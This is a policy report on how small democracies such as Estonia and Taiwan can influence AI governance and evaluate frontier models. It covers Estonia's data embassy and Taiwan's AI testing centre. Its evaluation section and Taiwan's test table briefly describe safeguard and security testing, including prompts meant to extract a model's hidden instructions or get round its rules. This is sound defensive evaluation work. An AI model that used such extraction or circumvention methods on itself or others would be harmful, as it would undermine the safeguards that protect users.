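# Small democracies in global AI governance and the evaluation of advanced AI models

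## What small states can bring to AI governance, and how to tell whether it works

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, tests and international agreements that governments and companies use to try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Small democracies pay to use those companies' models or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run the models.

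A state that builds no frontier models can still be harmed by them. Criminals can use a model against an Estonian hospital as easily as against an American one, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Finnish harms people in Finland. The Finnish government has to decide whether the tax office may use the model, what to tell schools, and whether to demand changes from the developer. It needs evidence about what the model can do and how it fails, and the company selling the model usually has the most. A small state can take the company's word, rely on a larger state's testers, or run tests itself, alone or with others. Testing also requires continued access to the model, which is less certain since the cut-off of foreign access in June 2026.

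Such a state may also want a say in the rules. Whether it can get one and how an outsider could tell both depend first on what "small" means.

### Which states count as small

Scholars have never settled which countries count as small states. Tom Long (2017) notes in *Small states, great power* that some studies include Turkey and Spain, while others cover only island microstates.

The simplest way to define a small state is by a population ceiling. The Forum of Small States, an informal group of countries that Singapore co-founded in 1992, admits states of ten million people or fewer, whatever their land area, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Introductory Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law* (2012). The ministry's *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026) puts the membership at 108, which is more than half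 the number of states in the UN. Estonia, Singapore, Switzerland, Costa Rica, Norway and Finland are all under the ceiling. Members that outgrow it keep their place. Zambia, whose UN ambassador was on the list for the Forum's fellowship visit in April 2026, now has some 20 million people, more than the Netherlands.

A population count also leaves out much of what makes a state weak. Taiwan has about 23 million people and the Netherlands about 18 million, so both are above the population cutoff. Long instead defines a small state as the weaker party in the relationship at issue. Taiwan is plainly small beside China, which claims it, and beside the United States, whose support has been crucial to its continued independence. The Netherlands is rich and home to the leading maker of advanced chip-making machines, but it is still the weaker party when Washington or Beijing presses it over who may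 buy them.

The drawback of the relational definition is that it covers nearly every country. Canada is small beside the United States, and in frontier AI almost every government is the weaker party in its dealings with the United States and China. A further term, middle power, describes a state that has more resources than a small one but cannot match the United States or China. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match either country's AI capabilities alone, though several together can keep some real choice over technology. The line between small and middle powers is loose, and the Netherlands is roughly on it. For AI, the relational definition is more useful because it identifies the dependence that causes the trouble. Population matters mainly where a body such as the Forum makes it a condition of entry.

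### Singapore's disputed standing as a democracy

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), a yearly rating of the world's political regimes, places Taiwan, the Netherlands, Estonia, Switzerland, Costa Rica, Norway and Finland in its top class, liberal democracy. It classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy, a state where several parties contest elections, but the elections are not free and fair enough, or speech and association not free enough, for it to count as a democracy. The report flags countries so close to a boundary that measurement error could have put them in the wrong class, and Singapore is not among them.

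Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) rates the country "Partly Free", with a score of 48 out of 100, made up of 19 out of 40 for political rights and 29 out of 60 for civil liberties. The ruling People's Action Party has dominated politics since 1959, under electoral and legal rules that allow some pluralism but limit the growth of opposition parties. Singapore scores 3 out of 4 for safeguards against corruption and 1 out of 4 for free and independent media. Taiwan scored 93 in the same edition, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rated second freest country in Asia by Freedom House* (2026).

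The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) rates Singapore more favorably. Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) lists Singapore among a handful of countries that have moved up from "hybrid regime" to "flawed democracy" since 2006 and stayed there. Singapore ranks 68th of 167, compared with 15th for Taiwan, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). Singapore's score of 6.18 out of 10 is near the bottom of the "flawed democracy" band, which starts at 6.

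Different methods probably explain part of the gap. The EIU averages five categories, one of which is how well the government functions, so competent administration can make up for weak political competition. V-Dem classifies any country without free and fair multiparty elections as an autocracy, however well it is governed. Calling Singapore a small democracy therefore means accepting the EIU's classification over V-Dem's. Singapore still belongs in the comparison because it is active in AI testing and in organising small states. But some of what it achieves may depend heavily on decades of rule by one party, which Estonia or Costa Rica could not copy.

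### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe first-aid advice in the national language. Its testers write 200 questions like those people ask an emergency line. Before they start, they decide that an answer passes only if two nurses agree that it gives the right first step and contains nothing dangerous. If 180 answers pass, the chatbot scores 90%.

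That score is useful but limited. Even if the 200 questions are a fair sample of what people ask, chance alone means the true pass rate could be anywhere between about 85% and 93%, so a rival model's score of 92% would not prove it better. The score also counts a clumsy answer about a sprained ankle the same as a wrong answer about choking, which could kill someone. Each test question stands alone, while frightened users ramble, leave things out and ask again. If the questions were already online, the model's training data may have included them. The developer could also replace the model next month, and the ministry's score would not apply to the new one.

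Governments evaluate models for different purposes. Tests of dangerous capability measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by finding a way into a power company's network. Tests of safeguards measure whether the refusals and filters meant to prevent such help withstand determined attempts to get round them. Capability and safeguards can vary independently, so a highly capable model may have strong safeguards and a weak one may have none. Tests of fit with a language or society check whether a model works as well in Estonian as in English, and whether it gets local law, history and manners right.

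A passed safety test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a single successful break-in proves that the safeguards can be broken. If testers try 200 times to talk a model past its safeguards and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a million such requests would produce 15,000 successes. Real attackers also pose a greater risk than a random sample of attempts would, because they share whatever works.

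A small state's contribution also depends on evaluator access, meaning whether its testers may use the public product, an early version, a version without safeguards, or the developer's internal information. A capability test on the public product may measure what the model refuses to answer rather than what it could answer, and companies have reasons to limit who gets the version without safeguards. Language tests need only the public product and people who speak the language and know the country, whom a small state already has. Small states can therefore probably contribute most easily on language and society, including to joint work such as that of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. However, the most alarming questions about frontier models are mostly about dangerous capabilities, where access matters more.

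### Where a small state's power comes from

Long starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of power as, in effect, the probability that B acts when A intervenes minus the probability that B would have acted anyway. By this measure, a small state that demands what a great power was already going to do has exercised no power.

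Long then sorts the power of small states by its source. Intrinsic power comes from something the state itself has. Panama has the land its canal runs through, and it used this to bring about major changes in American policy even while the United States controlled the canal, though it took nearly a decade. Derivative power comes from a tie to a stronger state. Portugal, a small ally of the United States, lobbied the branches of the American military to achieve wider policy aims or obtain resources. Collective power comes from acting with other states to achieve what none could alone. Small island states worked together on climate change, secured a special status as "small island developing states", and shamed the United States into shifting its position, though Long calls their success partial.

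States combine these types of power. In the 1970s Panama also gathered diplomatic backing from many small and medium states, using collective power to support an intrinsic claim.

Each source of power has limits. Derivative power can be large because it draws on a great power's strength, but the great power decides how to use that strength, and the small state can usually influence it only on a specific issue. A coalition will probably lose whenever a great power sees its fundamental interests at stake. Long thinks coalitions do better where other states' interests are diffuse or poorly defined, which may be encouraging for AI, since many governments have yet to work out what they want from AI testing. Permanent institutions also help. According to *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018), small states favour multilateral organisations because these narrow the gap in power, make diplomacy cheaper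 and constrain large states.

Another tradition holds that small states can change what other states regard as normal. Christine Ingebritsen, writing in the early 2000s, described the Scandinavian countries as promoters of norms, or shared expectations about how states ought to behave, in areas such as conflict resolution and environmental protection. This influence depends more on reputation than on armies or markets. Other governments accept Scandinavian mediators partly because they already think of Scandinavians as mediators. Small and middle powers were also instrumental in the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which went ahead without the great powers. Because this work is mostly slow and aimed more at the general environment than at any one outcome, as Long observes, its success is hard to show.

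In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), Robert Keohane questioned the assumption that small states can find strength in numbers. He thought that for a group of them to matter, it would have to be "so large that each state has minimal influence" (quoted in Long). Much the same dilemma applies to AI. Companies and great powers can ignore a demand from three small governments, while a demand from sixty will have gone through so many compromises that no single government will have had much influence over it. Keohane still wanted scholars to study small states as carefully as great powers if the small states could restrain a great power or get it to fight for them.

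Success stories alone are weak evidence of what works for small states, since failures leave fewer traces. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, tries to correct for this by pairing successes with failures. Leiden University's *Featured review* highlights Rwanda, which benefited from its relations with aid donors, and Zambia, where the donors were in control. A second review, India's World's *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, is more critical, judging that the book does not fully engage with the limits that economic dependence and entrenched hierarchies impose. This objection is serious for AI, because a government that rents both its models and the computers they run on from foreign companies has little leverage over those companies or the state that regulates them.

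### Five steps of influence

Claims that a small state "shaped" AI governance are cheap to make, and they can mean anything from attending a meeting to stopping a product launch. It helps to ask how far the state got:

1. A seat: it takes part in the body or meeting that deals with the matter.
2. An item on the agenda: the body discusses something the state wanted it to discuss.
3. Wording in a text: a declaration, standard or treaty contains language that the state put forward.
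4. A method others adopt: other governments, testers or companies use a test or procedure that the state developed.
5. A changed decision: a company or a great power does something it would not otherwise have done.

With each step, there are more possible alternative causes and usually fewer written records. For example, an imaginary country of five million people wants developers to check the safety of their models in small languages before release.

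The membership list clearly shows whether a small state has a seat, but the seat may mean very little. Perhaps the state was included because the organisers wanted somebody from the region.

A country's influence on the agenda is harder to establish. Minutes may show that its delegate proposed a session on small languages, but they are less likely to show that the chair had already planned one, or that four other delegations had informally asked for the same thing. A country that holds the chair can also get too much credit, because its name ends up on items it had nothing to do with.

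Wording is hard to trace to one country because many people edit the drafts. A sentence about "linguistic diversity" in the final declaration might come from the country's proposal, from an older declaration that the drafters copied, or from a bargain with a delegation that wanted something else. Comparing successive drafts would often reveal the source, but governments seldom publish them. A country can also win the text it wanted without changing anything in practice. Antigua and Barbuda, one of Long's examples, took the United States to the World Trade Organization and won at each stage of the dispute, but winning a ruling does not ensure that the United States will act on it.

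By the fourth step, testers in several other countries, who may never have met the country's delegates, begin to check models in small languages. They may have borrowed the method, or they may have faced the same problem and reached the same answer on their own. Reused question sets, copied scoring rules and credited code are good evidence of borrowing, but resemblance alone is poor evidence.

Suppose a company postpones a launch in a dozen languages a month after a small state's testers reported a fault. The report may have caused the delay, but the company's own staff may have found the same fault, a regulator in a market fifty times larger may have complained, or the lawyers may have become nervous about a lawsuit. The few people who know have reasons to keep quiet or to give whichever account flatters the company. Crediting the report requires Dahl's subtraction again, with an estimate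 of what the company would have done anyway. Long makes the same point about derivative power, where a scholar has to show that the great power would have acted differently without the small state. Measuring one small state's share of the influence is harder still and probably takes process-tracing, the reconstruction of how a decision came about from documents, dates and interviews. Only a handful of studies have attempted this measurement.

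States don't have to climb the steps in order. A state without a seat can still devise a test that others copy, which matters a great deal to Taiwan. A state with a powerful friend may get a decision changed without taking the earlier steps, as Portugal did, and without any declaration recording its influence. When states act together, even a well-documented success belongs first to the group. Dividing the credit among ten members is guesswork unless one of them wrote the draft or built the test.

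A small state's influence is also hard to judge over a short period. Panama needed nearly ten years to change the United States' position on a canal that ran through Panamanian territory. Government bodies for testing frontier models have existed only since late 2023, so the lack of a changed decision by the end of 2026 is weak evidence that a small state's approach has failed, and no evidence that it will work.

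## Estonia: keeping a digital state running through attack or occupation

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people on Russia's border, has been hardening its digital systems since 2007, so it has a far longer record to judge than any government body that tests frontier models. Its aim is digital resilience, or keeping the state's digital services, data and public debate working through an attack, an outage or the loss of a supplier. Other governments now use methods and institutions that came out of this effort. It is much less clear whether the effort also gives Estonia any say over AI.

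### The attacks of 2007

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots broke out, and on 27 April attackers began flooding Estonian websites with traffic, much of it from hijacked computers, so that real visitors could not reach them. Over about three weeks they hit the parliament, ministries, political parties, news sites and the largest banks. Hansapank, the biggest bank, lost its online service for an hour or two at a time on 9 and 10 May. Banks and agencies defended themselves partly by blocking traffic from abroad, which restored access within Estonia but cut off users in other countries.

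The attackers destroyed no data. Estonian ministers blamed Russia, but nobody proved that the Russian state had directed the attacks. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a local student, and fined him about €1,100. The damage was slight by later standards, but Estonians already banked and paid tax online, so attacks on websites interrupted services that people in most countries still used in person.

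The government adopted a national cyber security strategy in 2008. Volunteers formed a cyber unit within the Defence League, the country's voluntary defence force, and in 2011 the state made a single agency, the Information System Authority (RIA), responsible for protecting its networks. When an incident disrupts a critical service, RIA can now call on a cyber reserve made up of its own experts, staff from other state IT agencies and the Defence League's unit. RIA counted 886 incidents in March 2026, compared with 768 in January (*Situation in cyberspace*, 2026).

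### Data exchange and digital identity

Two of the systems Estonia would rely on in a crisis are older than the attacks. X-Road, which the state launched in 2001, lets public bodies and companies look up data in each other's databases without merging them. If the pension office needs a claimant's address, its server signs and encrypts a request and sends it directly to the population register's server. That server checks that the pension office is allowed to make the request, logs it and sends back only the address.

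This design has no central store of data for an attacker to destroy, and if one register is lost, the others keep running. However, a service that combines several registers is exposed to the weaknesses of each. If a benefit claim needs five registers that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, it will go through only about 95% of the time. X-Road also has some central components, which the members' servers use to determine whom to trust. Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll) has recommended that RIA regularly test whether it can recover them.

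Digital identity lets a service identify people remotely. An Estonian identity card has a chip holding two secret keys, one for logging in and one for signing documents. When a taxpayer logs in, the tax office's site sends the card a random challenge, the taxpayer types a PIN and the card signs the challenge. The certificate authority certifies whose keys they are, and the site checks with it that nobody has cancelled the card. A service that has moved abroad can identify its users the same way, provided the certificate authority is still running.

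The cards also made Estonia dependent on a foreign chip manufacturer. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chip that could have let attackers work out the secret keys of roughly 750,000 cards. The government suspended the certificates that November, and cardholders had to update them.

### The data embassy in Luxembourg

None of this helps if an invader seizes the buildings that house the servers. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 made that risk hard to ignore. That year Estonia and Microsoft tried keeping a copy of the State Gazette, which publishes the country's laws, on Microsoft's cloud. Estonia then looked for a site abroad that it could control itself. It now has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a room of Estonian servers in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government.

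e-Estonia (2020), the state's showcase for its digital services, listed ten sets of data for the room: the State Gazette, the court system's files, the treasury's system, and the registers of population, identity documents, taxpayers, businesses, land ownership, land parcels and pension insurance. Some might be live copies and others periodic backups. Medical records were not on the list.

The room's legal protection comes from the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, which the two prime ministers signed in June 2017. Luxembourg officials, including police and judges, may not enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, though approval is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Nobody may search or seize the data, and the equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Estonia wanted a treaty because it was unclear whether the Vienna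 Convention on Diplomatic Relations, written in 1961 for staffed embassies, would cover servers. Laura Kask, who speaks for the Estonian side in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, says her country did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

Estonia leases the room. International and EU law govern the agreement, Luxembourg's law fills any gaps, and either country can end it with 24 months' notice. These terms give Estonia less than Siim Sikkut, then the government's chief information officer, described when he told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

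A clause on what follows termination seems to have been written with occupation in mind. Luxembourg may hand over the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must guard them as it guards its own archives and release them only to a legal representative of the Estonian state. Since an occupier could install a government in Tallinn and send its own representative, the protection depends on whom Luxembourg recognises. Estonians have some reason for confidence, because the United States and others never recognised the Soviet annexation of 1940 and let Estonian diplomats keep working for half a century.

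How much the copies could restore is less certain. In 2018, shortly before the room opened, auditors found that officials were carrying backups of five of the ten critical databases to Estonian embassies every quarter, according to ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care*. Nobody had tested whether a working system could be rebuilt from them, and the databases' owners thought a quick restart was probably impossible because it would also require software and support staff. e-Estonia now says the data embassy can run the most critical services as well as store backups.

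The government has since taken on a much larger task, moving its main services to servers that are also abroad so that they stay reachable after a Russian invasion, as Il Post reported in *Il governo dell'Estonia si prepara a funzionare anche in caso di invasione* (2026). It wants all critical databases and systems to be able to run from outside the country by the first quarter of 2027. In June 2026, 13 of the 122 on the list could do so, according to a memo to the digital minister from Riigikontroll, the national audit office, *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta* (2026). Meeting the deadline would mean moving about twelve systems a month, nearly as many as had been moved in total by then. The auditors concluded that the government will miss it. Some 18 to 20 systems need rebuilding before they can run in a cloud, there are too few qualified staff,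 and three of the ten ministries' areas in the audit do not know how much money they need. Auditor General Janar Holm repeated the figure of 13 out of 122 to parliament on 12 November, according to Teige (2026), in *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips*.

The total cost of these measures is not known. Riigikontroll's *Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia investeeringud ja kulud* (2025) reports that the ministry in charge had no central view of the state's IT spending from 2019 to 2024, and that the state budget does not show the figures either. In the 2026 audit, none of the state's IT agencies could produce a documented comparison of the costs of different hosting options.

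### When a ministry loses its servers

Suppose a missile destroys the justice ministry's servers and any spare copies in Estonia. In 2018 the ministry's registry centre ran the State Gazette, the business and land registers, and the court files. All four are on the data embassy's list.

Much of the state would not notice at first. The tax, population and pension registers belong to other ministries, and X-Road still connects them. Identity cards still work. House sales, company registrations and court filings stop, and so does anything elsewhere that depends on them, such as a bank's check on who may sign for a company. Engineers would probably bring services back from Luxembourg in something like this order:

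| Order | What returns | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the laws in the State Gazette | Staff start the site from the copy and point its web address to Luxembourg |
| 2 | Looking up companies and landowners | The registers' software runs abroad, and X-Road accepts the new servers |
| 3 | Registering companies and selling property | Registrars recover the entries made since the last copy |
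| 4 | Filing and handling court cases | Courts, prosecutors and police reconnect their own systems |

The third step could be slow. If the last copy dates from midnight, fifteen hours of entries are missing. A flat sold that morning would still belong to the seller in the restored register, and the seller could sell it again. Registrars would have to collect the missing sales from notaries and banks before recording any new ones. A live copy would avoid most of this, though it would also copy any damage a hacker had done to the original.

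The order in the table is only a sensible guess. According to Riigikontroll, as of August 2026 the owners of Estonia's critical systems had not decided how quickly each system must restart abroad or how staff should test its recovery. Estonia also had no common method for deciding which systems count as critical.

The servers in Luxembourg also cannot help someone in Tartu whose phone has no connection. Estonia has several international cables and can switch traffic if one breaks, but the National Audit Office found in *The state can maintain a number of critical services* (2026) that the crisis plans do not cover how cable connections inside the country would keep working. The office's *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage* describes what would happen in an outage. People might be unable to call the emergency number and would have to go to a police, rescue or ambulance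 station. Public radio is the only national warning channel that would work without delays. Payments between banks would continue much more slowly, and card payments might fail altogether. The ministry wants telecommunications companies to reconnect the emergency call centres first, but neither its plans nor the companies' plans explain how, or with what resources.

If Estonia were occupied, a government in exile could use the copies to show who was a citizen and who owned which house, and perhaps to pay pensions to people who had fled. It could do little for those who stayed, because the occupier would control the networks.

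### From Estonian experience to international institutions

The best-known result of Estonia's experience is the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, which Estonia founded in May 2008 with Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain. The centre does research and runs training and exercises outside NATO's chain of command, and its member states pay for it. By 2023 it had 39 members, including non-NATO countries such as Japan and Ukraine. Estonia had proposed the centre in 2004, before the 2007 attacks that often get the credit for it, though the attacks probably made it easier to persuade the other founding countries.

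In 2009 the centre invited about twenty lawyers and technical experts, led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual* came out in 2013 with 95 rules, mostly about war. An expanded edition followed in 2017 with 154 rules, which also cover the far more common operations of peacetime. The experts judged, for instance, that the 2007 attacks on Estonia had not amounted to an armed conflict. The manual is not legally binding, and governments do not always agree with it. In 2018 Britain's attorney general rejected the manual's view that a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. Many government lawyers still start from its rules when they write their own positions. Estonia mainly hosted the work, since most of the experts who wrote the manual were foreigners.

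The Tallinn Mechanism, which dates from December 2023, matches Ukraine's civilian cyber defence needs with donors' money, equipment and training. Its founding members were Ukraine, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It raised some €200 million in about a year, most of it from countries much larger than Estonia. Several of the donors were already helping Ukraine, so some of this money would have arrived anyway, though probably with more duplication and gaps.

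Other states have copied Estonian systems. Finland adopted X-Road, and the two countries set up a joint institute in 2017 to develop it. In December 2018 Monaco agreed with Luxembourg to store sensitive data there with guarantees of immunity, on the model of Estonia's data embassy, according to *E-embassies in Luxembourg* on the Luxembourg government's website, Luxembourg.public.lu.

### AI in schools and foreign suppliers

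Estonia has been as quick to adopt AI as it was to adopt the internet. Its AI Leap programme, a partnership between the state and private donors, began in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers AI tools and training. It is named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet connections into Estonian schools in the late 1990s. Schools owned their Tiger Leap computers, but AI Leap's chatbots come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, which decide when to replace a model, what it costs and how much work to put into its Estonian. These companies could also lose permission to serve foreigners, a more realistic worry since the June 2026 cut-off. In an emergency, Estonia could run open-weight models on a Nordic consortium's computing infrastructure, in which it has a share, but they would probably be less capable than the best American models.

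The same dependence affects the plan for surviving an invasion. Besides the data embassy, Estonian agencies can put their systems on Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Web Services, but Riigikontroll found that they have no common criteria for choosing. The choice matters because the treaty with Luxembourg gives immunity only to the data embassy's room, not to data on an American company's cloud. American courts can order the company to hand over data that it stores abroad. A copy on Azure can make Estonia more resilient to a Russian missile strike, but it also exposes the country to decisions made in Washington. That can reduce its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to decide which digital systems it uses and under whose law they run. The auditors also found that the ministry had no central description of the threats to its hosting, such as a long failure of a commercial cloud.

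Estonia's neighbours have the same problem. On 6 November 2026 the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a joint statement in Copenhagen that the region relies too much on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure. Teige (2026), in *Estonia Confronts Its Tech Dependence*, describes it as a commitment to reduce that dependence. It points to closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting subsea cables, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), which mentions no budget, quota or deadline. The Nordic and Baltic Ministers for Digitalisation (2024) had already called for strong cable repair capabilities. Joint purchasing could matter more. The eight countries have about 34 million people, and a supplier that could ignore Estonia alone might offer the whole group better terms, such as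 a guaranteed period of service after a government orders it to stop. But a joint statement of this kind does not oblige any of them to buy together.

### Does resilience bring influence over AI?

Estonia's work on digital continuity could give it influence over AI governance in at least two ways. A government known for competence in cyber defence might be listened to on AI as well, much as Scandinavian mediators benefit from having mediated before. And a state that can survive the loss of a supplier can more easily support rules that the supplier dislikes. Estonia is not yet in that position, because 109 of its 122 critical systems cannot run abroad and American companies control some of its options for moving them.

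In cyber policy, Estonia has reached the fourth of the five steps of influence, at which others adopt a country's method. Monaco copied its data embassy, Finland runs X-Road, and government lawyers use a manual that Estonia did not write, though it hosted the project. Estonia has also raised cyber security at the United Nations.

Estonia's record on AI is thinner. It has a seat in the EU's Council, which decides on EU AI law together with the European Parliament, but that seat comes with EU membership and does not depend on Estonia's digital resilience. Before the telecommunications ministers met in June 2026, the government updated its positions on a package of changes to the AI rules, according to a memo by Kaljumäe, Krause and Heid (2026). Estonia was not a founding member of the international evaluation network, where the EU takes part as a single member. It has signed the September 2026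 call for control of frontier AI, which Norway and Finland launched.

Despite its digital reputation, Estonia does not always persuade even like-minded governments. The D9, a group of digitally advanced EU countries, issued a declaration in favour of EU-wide age verification online. Estonia did not get the wording it wanted and signed with a footnote opposing general age limits on social media and disproportionate measures that would make all users prove their age or identity.

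Estonia's cyber experience seems most likely to help with AI in testing whether models can break into computer networks. Such tests need realistic practice targets and people who know how real attacks unfold. The centre in Tallinn has both because it runs Locked Shields, a large annual exercise in which national teams defend simulated power grids and other systems against live attackers. If AI safety institutes in other countries tested frontier models on networks built for that exercise, Estonia would have a much stronger claim to influence on AI than its seat in Brussels gives it.

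## Taiwan: testing AI models while shut out of official bodies

Few governments would sign a treaty with Taiwan like the one that lets Estonia keep its data in Luxembourg, because China claims the island and only about a dozen countries have full diplomatic relations with it. Taiwan has been outside the United Nations since 1971, when the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and it is not listed as a member of the international evaluation network. Other governments still deal with it informally, partly because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

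Duncan Barron, an American voter-protection specialist, wrote in the Taipei Times that Cloudflare, an American internet company, estimated a thirty-fold rise in cyberattacks on Taiwan before the presidential election of January 2024. Chinese propaganda also reaches Taiwanese readers in a shared language. AI models learn that language mostly from mainland websites, according to a Nikkei Asia article summarised in 科技新報's *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026). In December 2023 the Taiwanese government opened a centre to test the models. The centre gives Taiwan something to offer foreign testers, whose official meetings it cannot attend.

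### Cut cables and civil defence

In February 2023 Taiwan's Matsu islands, near the Chinese coast, lost both of their undersea cables within a week. Taiwanese officials suspected a Chinese fishing boat and a Chinese freighter, but did not establish that either crew had acted deliberately. The roughly 13,000 islanders had to share a microwave radio link that carried a small fraction of their usual traffic. Text messages took minutes to send, and guesthouses could not confirm bookings. Repairs took about fifty days. In a later case, a Taiwanese court in 2025 jailed a Chinese captain for three years for deliberately breaking a cable to the Penghu islands.

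The main island also depends on undersea cables. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, founded in August 2022, planned terminals for low-orbit satellites at some 700 sites so that the government could keep giving orders and warnings if every cable failed. Satellites can carry only a small fraction of the cables' traffic, so most people would still lose their ordinary internet service. The backup depends on foreign companies. Talks with SpaceX's Starlink failed because SpaceX wanted majority ownership of the local business, which Taiwanese law did not allow, so the ministry turned to the European operator OneWeb.

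President Lai Ching-te set up the Whole-of-Society Defense Resilience Committee in June 2024, a month after taking office. He convenes it every quarter, with members from government, industry, universities and civil society. It covers energy, medical care and shelters, communications and finance, supplies, and civilian training. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Push for Societal Resilience* (2026) describes its results so far. In 2025 the interior ministry merged its air-raid and disaster drills and held them alongside the army's main annual exercise. The largest supermarket chain took part in air-raid drills. The government has picked 5,953 sites for rationing food, water, oil and salt, and 4,520 temporary shelters with room for about three million people, or 12.76% of the population. Some ministries aim to keep society running for six months, though they call this an interim goal.

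The legislature approved about NT$150 billion (US$5 billion) for resilience in October 2025, and the previous government had pledged NT$564.5 billion over ten years to harden and decentralise the power grid. The grid may matter more than the satellites, because satellite terminals need electricity and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

### Falsified content and early warnings

The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, counted 1.33 million items of "controversial information" from China in 2023 and 2.16 million in 2024, a rise of 62%. Such items need not involve AI or even be false, and the bureau does not appear to have published detailed rules for what qualifies. Barron describes them as the work of generative AI and does not say how the bureau counted them. The total depends heavily on whether a thousand copies of one post count once or a thousand times, and on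 how analysts decide that an account works for Beijing. Better detection would also raise it. The figures are good evidence that Taiwan faces a large volume of hostile content, but they are too imprecise to show how much of the increase comes from AI.

Taiwan's best-known answer to disinformation is "pre-bunking", which means explaining a trick to people before they encounter it. For example, Taiwanese poll workers hold up each paper ballot for onlookers to see as they count. If the election commission explains this long before the vote, a fake video of secret ballot-stuffing is less likely to fool people. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now a roving cyber ambassador, has said this approach works without the need to "resort to censorship", according to the Taipei Times.

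Schools teach pupils to spot hoaxes, and ministries try to answer false stories in as little as 60 minutes. Volunteers and charities do much of the checking. One group, MyGoPen, handled up to 3,000 claims a day through the messaging app LINE before the 2024 election. AI helped compare and translate, and people made the final judgement. Barron credits these efforts with an election without major incident. They may well have helped, but nobody knows how the election would have gone without them, and other democracies with no such programme have also held quiet elections.

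### How the AI Evaluation Center tests a product

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC), starting with language models. Meta and Microsoft supported the center, which offered free testing at first and planned to charge later, according to the European Chamber of Commerce Taiwan's *MODA inaugurates AI evaluation centre* (2023). The first model it tested was TAIDE, which the government had funded.

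*人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), draft guidelines from the ministry's Administration for Digital Industries (數位產業署), sets out the testing method. The Industrial Technology Research Institute and the National Institute of Cyber Security carried out the work on the guidelines. A central committee makes policy, a technical group reviews the tests, and developers apply voluntarily to a testing laboratory. The guidelines borrow their risk levels from the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, and recommend testing only for high-risk uses of language models, such as screening job applicants. They class chatbots as limited risk and let companies decide whether to test them, so the recommendation does not cover the AI products that most people use.

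The test software connects to the model through its API, the channel that programs use to send it questions, and works out the share of correct answers. The sample code addresses OpenAI's public interface, so a tester needs no special access. The guidelines name ten qualities to evaluate, but give test procedures for only five:

| Quality | What the tester does | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
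| Accuracy | Asks for text that calls for a term specific to Taiwan, for instance in a translation | The model uses the Taiwanese term |
| Reliability | Builds a short text around chosen words and asks for its keywords, or misspells a word | The model recovers the right words |
| Security | Sends text designed to extract hidden instructions or get round the model's rules | The attack fails |
| Privacy | Asks questions that might draw out identity, telephone or credit card numbers | The answer contains nothing in those formats |
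| Fairness | Repeats a question while changing one of 16 traits, such as age, religion or pregnancy | The answer stays the same |

The other five are safety, explainability, resilience, transparency and accountability. Tang has said that the centre tests a broader range of risks than its counterparts elsewhere. This was true of its list of headings, but less true of the tests that existed in March 2024.

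An accuracy item might use the English sentence "This soup contains potatoes." The software sends it to the model with a short instruction in Chinese to translate it into traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. In mainland China the ordinary word for potato is *tudou*, but in Taiwan *tudou* usually means peanut, and a potato is a *malingshu*. A model that writes *tudou* rightly fails, even if its traditional characters are correct, because a Taiwanese diner with a peanut allergy would think the soup was unsafe to eat.

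Even such a simple item can be scored wrongly. Another Taiwanese word for potato is *yangyu*, and a program that looks only for *malingshu* would mark it as a mistake. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At a high temperature, the same model might write *malingshu* eight times in ten and *tudou* twice, so a single attempt would score it at either 100% or zero. The guidelines require testers to match the product's own settings, which helps, but they do not specify how many times to repeat a question or set a pass mark.

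### School exams and "Taiwan values"

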